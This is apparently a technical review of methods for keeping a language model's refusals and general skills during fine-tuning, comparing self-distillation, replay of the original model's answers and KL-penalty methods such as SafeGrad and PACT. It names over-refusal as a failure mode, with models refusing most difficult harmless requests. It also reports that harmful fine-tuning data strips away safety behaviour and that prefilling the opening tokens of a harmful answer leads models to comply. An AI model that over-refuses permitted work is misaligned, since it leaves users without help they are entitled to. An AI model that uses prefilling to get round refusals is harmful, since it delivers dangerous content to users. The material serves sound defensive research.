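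The answers were correct, so the loss more likely comes from teaching the model a way of reasoning it has never practised. In training, a model develops habits for how to lay out steps, when to check them and how to break a problem into parts, and text from another source replaces those habits. Qwen models trained on Llama-8B's answers to everyday Alpaca prompts kept most of their scores on MMLU, which requires only single-letter answers, but some became much worse at competition maths, which takes long reasoning. Answers from models stronger than the ones being trained also did damage.

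This complicates the gradient-based account. The students assigned even lower probability to another model's lists of three-digit numbers than to that model's chat answers, yet training on the lists did less harm, presumably because a list of numbers carries no style of reasoning. How improbable the text is therefore matters less than which habits it displaces. The damage also appears to be shallow, since a little training on chat answers the student had written earlier, on topics unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of the lost performance. Guo and colleagues found much the same for refusals.

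In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) saw a similar loss in a model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without reasoning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, even though it had been trained on that subject.

The source of the text also matters when the new data is about safety. In a matched comparison, *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) replaced safety responses from an external source with verified ones from the model itself, and over-refusal fell from 15.20% to 5.20%.

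### Training on replies the new model writes

Rewritten replies match the original model's style, but the new model moves away from the original as it trains, while the text stays the same. The 2026 version of SDFT removes this mismatch by using on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model in training. In the clinic's case, each step would go as follows:

1. The new model, called the student, receives only the mother's message and writes a reply.
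2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the message together with the receptionist's reply. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's reply, it computes how probable each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position.

If the student begins "You can book an appointment", the teacher might give "online" a low probability as the next word and "today" a high one, because the reply in the teacher's prompt offers a slot this afternoon. This corrects the student at the point where it was about to go wrong. With rewriting, the student would only have trained on a finished reply that it had not begun itself.

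The method relies on the teacher answering correctly while staying close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a test of calling software tools. The model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with a worked example in the prompt. With the example, it diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

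They then trained the same model on about 20,000 medical questions. The six general tests in the table cover common sense, coding, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness.

| Model | New medical questions | Average of six general tests | TruthfulQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 40.2% | 65.4% | 47.3% |

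On science questions and tool use, the student also learned more and forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning. But none of the six tests includes harmful requests, so these results don't show whether the student still refuses them. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring safety, and the student's score on it barely changed. Paramkusham's Gemma model scored lower on the same test after healthcare training.

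Some evidence suggests that the technique can pass safety behaviour to the student if the teacher's prompt asks for it. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) gave a frozen teacher a safety instruction instead of a worked example. For the safety they gained, the students lost less reasoning ability than students trained on fixed safety examples, even examples the model had written itself. Training mostly changed the first few tokens, which determine whether a model complies. A receptionist's reply contains no such instruction, though, so the experiment shows how to add safety but gives the clinic little evidence about how to keep it.

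On-policy training takes more computation and time than rewriting. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times the running time, since the student must write a new reply at each step. It also needs a fairly capable model, because the teacher has to make good use of the example in its prompt. On science questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but four points better on one with 7 billion and seven points better on one with 14 billion. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt contains no such text. Leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss mostly fixes this.

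After each training step, the teacher's weights also move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's, so the student's reference is no longer exactly the original model. Keeping the teacher frozen at the original weights gave worse results, while copying the student's weights exactly made training unstable. Repeated rounds of self-distillation have a separate safety failure, which relates to how the reference is updated.

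### Why a model's own samples keep it close to the original

The evidence for on-policy data comes largely from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025), which found that a fine-tuned model's divergence from the original on the new task predicts how much it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers among those it samples, causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, so they compared four training methods on science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also pushed the model away from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong ones.

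Suppose the original model could give three acceptable replies to the mother's message, A, B and C, and the receptionist typed C. Each column of the table after the first is a possible training target.

| Reply | Original | Own acceptable replies | Model shown the staff's reply | Staff's reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.70 | 1 |
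| Anything unacceptable | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(new‖original) | | 0.92 | 2.90 | 4.61 |

The second target comes from sampling replies, discarding the unacceptable ones and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. *RL's Razor* proves that no other distribution with only acceptable replies has a smaller KL(new‖original). Here the divergence is ln(1/0.40), or 0.92 nats, because the acceptable replies started with a combined probability of 0.40. The target in ordinary fine-tuning is reply C alone, which has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. The proof concerns KL(new‖original), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖new). In the small image experiment, however, KL(new‖original) predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

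Both versions of SDFT aim at the third target, in which the staff's reply has made C much more likely even though A and B were just as good. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Denser ≠ Better* that a target of this kind is never closer to the original than the rescaled one with the same success rate. The extra divergence equals the divergence between the two targets, here 2.90 − 0.92 = 1.98 nats. Although the student's samples determine where the corrections fall, their content comes from the teacher, which may favour one acceptable reply for no good reason. The clinic may well want C, though, if that is how its staff handle fevers.

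A low-divergence target isn't sufficient to prevent forgetting either. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the original model once, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs, or passes over the data. The argument above implies that those answers come from the closest possible target, yet the model still forgot a great deal. It forgot little or nothing when they sampled new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. A plausible reason is that a model trained repeatedly on one fixed sample starts to fit the wording of those answers and overshoots the target. Divergence on the new task also did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so the rule in *RL's Razor* is less general than it first looked.

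This suggests that the clinic could easily improve on the 2024 method by having the partly trained model rewrite the dialogues again before each epoch. Nobody has shown that this preserves the model's refusals, and the original model would no longer be doing the rewriting.

### Limits of self-distillation

Wang and colleagues tested SDPO, which is closely related to the 2026 method and puts a correct solution or feedback in the teacher's prompt. They trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a frozen teacher, the model learned mathematics quickly, and its accuracy on competition problems rose from 32.71% to 56.42%. By the end of the sequence, accuracy had fallen to 34.38% on competition problems and 9.93% on tool use. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, performance collapsed to near zero after the third subject. With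 GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose model learned three subjects in turn and retained all of them. Both results can be right, because the methods, tasks and training settings differ. The clinic would be wise to assume that a single round of fine-tuning is safer than repeated rounds, and to retest carefully if it plans to add new dialogues every month.

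Wang and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst on tasks moderately similar to the training data. Performance improved on very similar tasks and mostly held steady on very different ones, but scores on a test of graduate-level science fell after training on any of the four subjects. They didn't test safety, but if the pattern extends to it, forgetting in the clinic's model would be worst on requests about overdoses and poisons, which resemble triage without being part of it.

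Self-distillation can also make models that reason at length less accurate. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models with a teacher that had the full solution in its prompt. All five got worse at competition maths, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Because the teacher had the solution, it gave low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", which these models use when they go back and correct themselves. The students learned to write shorter, more confident reasoning without having the solution that justified the confidence.

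The solution in the prompt caused the loss in accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger teacher corrected it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer lowered accuracy less, which may explain why Olmo-3-7B-Think improved from 31.2% to 43.7% when Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on medical answers without reasoning. In one test, Kaur and colleagues also avoided the loss by switching off the model's reasoning during training and switching it back on afterwards. They did not examine whether the habit of reconsidering also matters when a model reasons about a dangerous request.

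Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, tried to reconcile these findings with 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, how fast the teacher changed, and the direction of the KL divergence, and they measured learning and retention separately. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most on most tasks, but in those cases it retained 3 to 21 points less on general tests. At equal levels of learning, self-distillation retained more in 17 of 20 comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and 14 of 20 on Ministral 3 3B. A clinic that judged its model only on triage might still prefer ordinary fine-tuning, because the advantage of self-distillation is in how much the model retains for a given amount of learning.

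Who wrote the text made almost no difference to retention, with a median gap of under one point. This counts against the view that on-policy data is what protects a model, at least when the model learns from a teacher's full probabilities. The speed of the teacher mattered more. On Qwen, a slowly moving teacher improved learning and reduced retention by a median of less than half a point, while the fastest one left the model no better at the new task than before training, or worse. The best speed varied with the task and the model, so the clinic would have to find it by experiment. As in the 2026 SDFT paper, the retention tests included TruthfulQA but no harmful requests. The evidence on refusals for either version of SDFT comes mainly from the 2024 keyword test.

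## How does replaying the original model's responses work?

Rewriting changes the clinic's dialogues. Replay leaves them as the staff typed them and adds a second set of examples, in which the original model responds to other prompts. The clinic would go about it as follows:

1. Collect prompts, say 5,000, that cover the behaviour it wants to keep.
2. Run each prompt through the original model before any training, and save the response.
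3. Discard any responses that the new model shouldn't learn.
4. Shuffle the saved pairs in with the 5,000 dialogues and fine-tune on the mixture.

The loss then covers prompts outside the clinic's data, so if a change to the weights improves triage but worsens the answer to a replayed question, the loss on that question rises.

### Building the replay set

Replay traditionally meant storing real examples of earlier tasks, which people who download a chat model rarely have. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had the model generate examples instead. They showed the starting model two sample exercises and had it write a new one with an answer. The latest version of the model then answered the new question, and its answer replaced the original. Finally, they grouped the examples into 20 clusters and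 kept those nearest the centre of each.

Llama-2-7b-chat learned five tasks in turn this way. Its final score for overlap with reference answers averaged 52.6, compared with 32.3 without replay and about 51 with stored real examples. The method still needed 1% of the real data as samples.

Several later recipes take their prompts from public collections and keep only the second step, in which the model to be preserved writes the answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, used 9,600 prompts split equally among instruction following, academic questions, maths, coding and translation. The original model answered each prompt once, in its normal chat format and in at most 512 tokens. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, which makes sense if the aim is to record what the original model does, including its mistakes.

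The sampling temperature affects how closely the replayed responses match the original model's behavior. At temperature 1, the model draws each token from its own probabilities, and both Shi and colleagues and Marek and colleagues used that setting. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. In the earlier example of the forged prescription, the original model opened with "I", "Sorry" or "Sure" with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A temperature of 0.5 squares these and rescales them to about 0.853, 0.146 and 0.0002. The replayed responses would look cleaner, but they would train the new model toward a narrower version of the original, with "Sorry" as an opening about half as often.

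Filtering is a more direct way to remove the "Sure" responses. If the clinic discards them and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the new target is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, from the original. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, no model that always refuses this request could be closer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) automates the filtering. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful and harmless prompts, and a separate guard model keeps the responses it classifies as safe. Because *ThinkSafe* aims to make reasoning models safer than they were, the prompts also include an instruction that makes safe responses more likely. A clinic that wants to keep its assistant's behaviour the same should filter lightly. If the guard model rejected frank answers about paracetamol doses but accepted refusals, the assistant would learn to over-refuse.

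### Why replay amounts to a KL penalty

Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of a whole response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the new model's. The forward KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\big[\ln p_0(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part depends only on the original model, so training can't change it. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, averaged over the original model's responses. On average, replay therefore has the same gradient as the KL penalty, as Marek and colleagues point out.

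In the three-token example, model A had begun to comply and gave "Sure" a probability of 0.30, and the KL penalty's gradient on that token's logit was 0.29. Under replay, the gradient depends on which token the original model produced. In 99% of samples that token is "I" or "Sorry", and the gradient is 0.30. In the other 1% it is "Sure", and the gradient is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, which makes compliance more likely. The average is 0.297 − 0.007 = 0.29, the same as the KL penalty's gradient.

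The gradient from a single sample is noisy even when the new model hasn't changed. The KL penalty then has zero gradient, but a sampled "I" still pushes the probability of "I" up, and a sampled "Sorry" pushes it down. These pushes cancel only when averaged over many samples.

Sampling noise alone can harm the model. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on the model's own responses, sampled at temperature 1. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits, fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each batch differs slightly from the model's output distribution, so training on it changes the model. The saved responses then no longer match the model being trained.

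### Whose words the model learns

The equivalence holds only for responses sampled from the original model. Marek and colleagues used other text in their Verilog experiment. They tried to get replay text from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by giving it only the token that marks the start of a document. It produced material resembling its earliest training data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code, so they used training text from OLMo 3, another developer's model, instead.

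The KL penalty worked equally well on both kinds of text. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay, possibly because the model had to learn to write that text as well as Verilog. So text from another model is harmless as long as the fine-tuned model is trained to match the original's probabilities on it, rather than to reproduce it.

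The same distinction has large effects on safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on coding, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in three different orders. To each task's 5,000 examples they added 500 from a public safety dataset, made up of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. In some runs the model was trained on the responses supplied with the dataset, and in others it was trained to match the original model's logits on the same text.

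| Training | Harmful requests it complied with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With the original's logits as the target | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| With the dataset's responses as the target | 1.0% | 66.4% |

Only the logit-matching runs use the original model as the standard. They kept the model about as safe as it was at the start, so it still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The supplied responses made it far safer, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests, which would make it close to useless for a nurse.

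### Which prompts to replay

The tests in the Verilog experiment covered only science and general knowledge, and such tests can miss most of the damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on short answers about recent biomedical articles or engineering texts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, by only 0.4 points on average, but it lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 44.9. The models had picked up the terse style of the training answers, and their median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter encouraging a friend to vote.

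They then varied the replay data and the target while keeping most other settings the same. The losses are in percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects.

| Data and target used to preserve behaviour | Loss on IFEval | Average loss on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning data, original's probabilities | 43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text generated from a start token, original's probabilities | 14.2 | 9.2 |
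| General prompts, a dataset's answers | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| General prompts, original's sampled answers | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| General prompts, original's answers and probabilities | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The start-token text, which looked effective in the Verilog experiment, did much worse here, probably because it contains documents and the tests require chat responses. The penalty on the fine-tuning data barely protected instruction following, but it covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the others, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. The last two rows differ only in the noise described above. A customer of a hosted service, who can supply text but not probabilities, would therefore have lost little in this experiment.

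Shi and colleagues also ran both methods from the previous section. Rewriting the training answers left an average loss of 11.5 points, and on-policy self-distillation left 14.2. Models trained with either method also learned less of the new material than those trained with replay. Shi and colleagues did not tune each rival method separately, but the gap is wide, and a gap is to be expected because rewriting and self-distillation train only on the new subject, while replay covers the kinds of prompt in the general tests. Because of that overlap, the result doesn't show whether replay preserves abilities missing from the replay data. Shi and colleagues say they haven't tested this, and they name safety as one such ability.

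There is some evidence that replay protects more than the tasks it includes. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, gave a frozen Qwen3-4B descriptions of four familiar tests, had it write questions and answers for them, and mixed these into training on a Chinese-language task. Accuracy on four other tests rose by an average of 1.1 points with replay and fell by 4.3 without it. But those tests also cover reasoning and common sense, so they resemble the replayed material much more than refusing to help with a poisoning does.

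Cho and colleagues tested whether the original model could choose what to replay while they trained Qwen3 models on medical exam questions. When there was room to replay only two of the four tests, the 4-billion-parameter model's choice kept 95.7% of the answers it had previously got right on other tests, against 92.9% with a random choice. The two smaller models chose no better than chance.

In a pilot where a 1.7-billion-parameter model also proposed new tasks, accuracy fell on the medical questions and on all four of the other tests. There was no comparison run, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the proposals caused, and part of the worst drop came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Still, the pilot gives the clinic no reason to let the model write the list unaided.

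### How much to replay

Replay can slow learning if it replaces task data. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues fixed the training set at 256 examples and used 59 of them for replay. This reduced the worst drop in score on another test from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the improvement on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. These changes are small and come from two runs each. Shi and colleagues instead added one replayed response for every task example, and their models learned as much as they did without replay.

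The clinic should therefore keep all 5,000 dialogues and accept a longer training run, provided the model has enough spare capacity to learn from both the dialogues and the replayed responses. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the replayed responses contained roughly ten times as many tokens as the task data, but training on the biomedical questions took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model. The clinic can also reuse the saved responses whenever it fine-tunes the same original model again.

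Much larger projects use the method too. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how Locai Labs adapted NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to add Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of command-line tools. The original model answered chat prompts from UltraChat, a public collection, with and without written reasoning. Those 8,200 answers made up 7% of the training examples. Because NVIDIA publishes Nemotron's training data, Drayson could also add some of it, along with more reasoning by the original model. Together, the answers, the published data and the extra reasoning made up 22% of the training examples.

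Jupiter-N matched the original on school maths and followed instructions better. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, its harmful completion rate was 73.4% without reasoning (78.6% for the original) and 53.8% with reasoning (55.4% for the original). Fine-tuning evidently didn't make the model more dangerous on this test, though the original's rates were already high.

Drayson did not train a full-size version without replay, so the full-size model's results may not be due to replay. Early trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron were mixed. Adding replay raised the IFEval score from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the original's 88.7%, but the maths score stayed near 81%, below the original's 85.8%. Other settings also changed between those runs.

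### Restoring behaviour after fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, mixed with the model's own responses to prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset. The mix needed at least 30% replay to preserve most of the model's instruction following, and replay alone did not preserve all of it at any proportion. Responses from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well than the model's own responses.

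So the company added a repair stage with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The fine-tuned model responded to Tulu 3 prompts, the original model computed the probability of each token in those responses, and training reduced KL(new‖original). This resembles the on-policy self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher's prompt contains no worked answer and the training doesn't involve the new subject.

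| Qwen3-8B | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% replay | 36% | 79% |
| Same model after the repair stage | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered most of the remaining loss, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved. It probably helped that the model still passed 79% of the instruction tests before the repair, so its samples contained plenty of good behaviour to reinforce. Training with KL(new‖original) is poor at bringing back responses that a model has almost stopped giving.

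A clinic that has already deployed a damaged assistant could try the same repair without touching its dialogues, as long as it still has the original model's weights. But Thinking Machines measured instruction following, not refusals, and a model that now complies with nearly every harmful request would be harder to repair.

### Why everyday prompts contain few refusals

Most replay sets contain very few requests that the original model would refuse. Text generated from a start token consists mainly of articles and code. *Magpie* (2024) gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes a user's question and then answers it. This produces data closer to real use, but harmful instructions or responses still made up less than 1% of it. At that rate, the clinic's 5,000 replay examples would include fewer than 50 harmful ones, and the original model might not have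 refused all of those.

Refusals are also short, which can dilute them further. Suppose the set contains 50 refusals of 40 tokens each, and the other answers average 340 tokens, as Shi and colleagues' did. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, refusals account for about 0.1% of the replay term. Averaging within each response first, as Shi and colleagues do, raises their share to 1%. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only 50 examples, but those were safety examples chosen for the purpose, and they weren't mixed with thousands of answers about history and algebra.

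The clinic would do better to add such prompts deliberately. It can take harmful requests from a public safety dataset and replace the dataset's responses with the original model's, so that the training examples reflect what the original model refuses rather than what the dataset's makers chose to refuse. It would probably have to write the harmful medical requests itself.

Harmless requests that sound harmful belong in the replay set, as well as among the reference prompts for a KL penalty. In runs that combined the dataset's responses with the original model's logits, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado increased the share of harmless requests from 30% to 50% of the 500 examples. The Mistral model's refusals of difficult harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

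## How well do these methods keep refusals?

In published tests, models fine-tuned under a constraint that keeps them close to the original keep most of their refusals, often even when a tenth of the training examples show compliance with harmful requests. But the methods with the best results also rely on harmful prompts, classifiers or prewritten refusals, which the fine-tuner has to supply. Researchers measure refusals more often than any other behaviour the clinic wants to keep, but they rarely check whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests.

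### Why the first few tokens matter

Most refusals open with one of a few phrases. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

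They also measured the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model at each position of a harmful answer, and found it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had changed how the model begins its response to a harmful request, but had little effect on how it continues a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of such an answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

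A fine-tuned model that matched the original perfectly would have the same weakness. To remove it, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then changes to a refusal. The 40-token attack then worked only 4.5% of the time. To protect the model's other behaviour, they used replay, mixing in responses the model had given to harmless Alpaca prompts before this training.

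Safety that sits in so few tokens is easy to lose. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its probabilities changed most at the start of the response. This suggests holding the opening close to the original and leaving the rest of each reply free to change. The constrained objective of Qi and colleagues does so by shrinking the gradient at tokens where the new model has already moved. Let $r$ be the new model's probability of the next token in the training reply, divided by the original's. The objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

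$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the first training step $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The constant $\beta$ is 0.5 for the first token of the reply, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made the third token ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, and learning there has almost stopped. The same increase at the twentieth token leaves a weight of 0.89.

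With this objective, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the harmful rate to only 4.6%. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised it to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Later work on code models suggests that protecting the opening of a response does not always prevent harmful output. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code examples, then looked at 32 harmful requests for which the model still gave refusal openings a probability of at least 90%. On 22 of them, the model began to refuse but then produced harmful content.

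SafeHold, a method from Tian and colleagues, uses eight harmful prompts that the fine-tuner chooses before training. At every step, one loss term penalises KL(new‖original) on the first token of the response to each prompt, which keeps the opening close to the original model's. Another term trains the model to produce a fixed two-sentence refusal. Tian and colleagues trained five code-capable models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of malicious coding requests. The average harmful rate was 95.1% with no defence, 71.9% with the KL term alone, 43.3% with the written refusal alone and 23.1% with both. Increasing the weight of the KL term did not make up for leaving out the written refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the weight from 0.6 to 1.5 cut the harmful rate from 76.7% to 47.2%, but at 3.0 the rate was 92.4%.

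The original models complied with 52.0% of these requests, so SafeHold could not have reached 23.1% just by matching them. Most of the improvement comes from the written refusal, so SafeHold is closer to extra safety training than to a way of preserving the original models' behaviour.

### When the training data contains harmful examples

The clinic's dialogues are presumably harmless, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't assume that their data is harmless too. Harmful examples make the task loss reward the responses that the constraint should prevent.

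SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, deals with this conflict in the gradient. Each step computes one gradient from the fine-tuning data, $g_{\text{task}}$, and another from a KL penalty on safety prompts, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, the task update would work against safety, and SafeGrad removes the opposing part:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

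With $g_{\text{task}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 2)$, the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient and updates the weights.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples after replacing some of them with harmful ones. When 20% of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful rate of 54.1%. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data lowered it to 32.7%, and using those examples with the gradient correction lowered it to 11.7%. Using the original model's probabilities as the target instead of the written refusals lowered it to 4.4%.

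The correction may account for only part of SafeGrad's result. SafeGrad uses a batch of safety prompts at every step, so the model trains on them far more often than with simple mixing. The task and safety gradients also barely conflict. Even when a quarter of the data was harmful, their cosine similarity was −0.05, so the removed part was only about 5% as long as the task gradient.

There is stronger evidence for using the original model's probabilities. When a tenth of the training data was harmful and only ten safety prompts were used, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6% with those probabilities as the target and 31.5% with written refusals. A full distribution evidently holds much more information about how the original model refuses than a single sample does. The test conditions were favorable, though, because the harmful training examples, safety prompts and test requests all came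 from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. SafeGrad also used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

The method in *Learning to Stay Safe* changes the strength of the penalty instead. Before training, a simple classifier learns to recognise harmful prompts from the original model's internal activations. During training it gives each batch a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

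$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8s$$

The paper's main text defines the penalty as KL(new‖original), but its appendix computes KL(original‖new). With the appendix's version, the original model makes up 10% of the ideal blend described earlier on a batch that scores 0, and 90% on a batch that scores 1.

Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained this way on Alpaca data that included 1% to 9% harmful examples. Their harmful rate averaged 3.9%, compared with 83.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. When all the data is harmful, a fixed penalty does about as well as the adaptive one. Two of the models had rates of 9.3% and 6.7% with $\beta$ held at 0.9, and 9.1% and 6.7% with the adaptive penalty. Any advantage of adapting the penalty must come from letting the model learn more freely from harmless examples.

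That freedom lets refusals weaken for a fine-tuner like the clinic. After fine-tuning on harmless maths data, the average harmful rate was 9.5% with the adaptive penalty and 16.1% without it, up from 3.9% for the original models. The classifier presumably rates arithmetic as safe, so the penalty stays near its minimum while refusals erode for reasons unrelated to harmful content.

Harmful examples can also make the original model a poor safety reference. Computing the penalty on such an example requires giving the original model a harmful request followed by the start of a compliant answer. As the experiments with supplied openings showed, the model may well continue that answer, and the penalty would then encourage the new model to do the same.

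*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PACT. PACT runs the original model a second time on the answer without the request, then takes a weighted average of the two sets of logits. The second set's weight is between 0.27 and 0.73 at the start of the response and decreases later.

PACT also restricts the penalty to 50 "safety tokens". To find them, Wang and colleagues had a chat model respond to harmful questions, compared its token probabilities with those of its base model, and kept the tokens with the largest average increase. "I", "cannot" and "but" are among the top ten. Tokens with a larger increase count for more in the penalty.

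The researchers then added these parts one by one while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news, with 10% harmful examples in the data. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful rate of 95.0%. A plain KL penalty over the whole vocabulary lowered it to 73.0%, limiting the penalty to safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Correcting the reference with a second run of the original model lowered the rate to 10.5%, a larger drop than the choice of tokens produced. The final version, which adds the fading weight, had a rate of 13.5%.

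With these changes, PACT no longer trains the model to match the original's actual outputs. In the forged prescription example, suppose that "I" and "Sorry" are both safety tokens and that "I" has three times the weight of "Sorry". Between these two openings, the original produces "I" 71% of the time, but the weighted target is 88%, so even a model identical to the original would incur a penalty.

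### Results with harmless and harmful data

Each percentage below is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response. The last column shows how many points the method raised or lowered the task score compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of data | Method | Model and task | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the method | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Constrained objective | Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | −1.6 |
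| 0% | Constrained objective | Llama-2-7B-Chat, maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | −4.3 |
| 0% | PACT | Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | −2.3 |
| 0% | Adaptive penalty | Five models, maths | 3.9% | 16.1% | 9.5% | +3.6 |
| 1–9% | Adaptive penalty | Five models, Alpaca | 3.9% | 83.2% | 3.9% | −2.0 |
| 5–25% | SafeGrad | Gemma-3-4B, sentiment | not given | 49.4% | 4.0% | −0.6 |
| 10% | PACT | Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% | −0.8 |
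| 10% | PACT | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | −0.8 |
| 100% | Constrained objective | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | no task |
| 100% | Adaptive penalty | Five models | 3.9% | 96.9% | 5.4% | no task |
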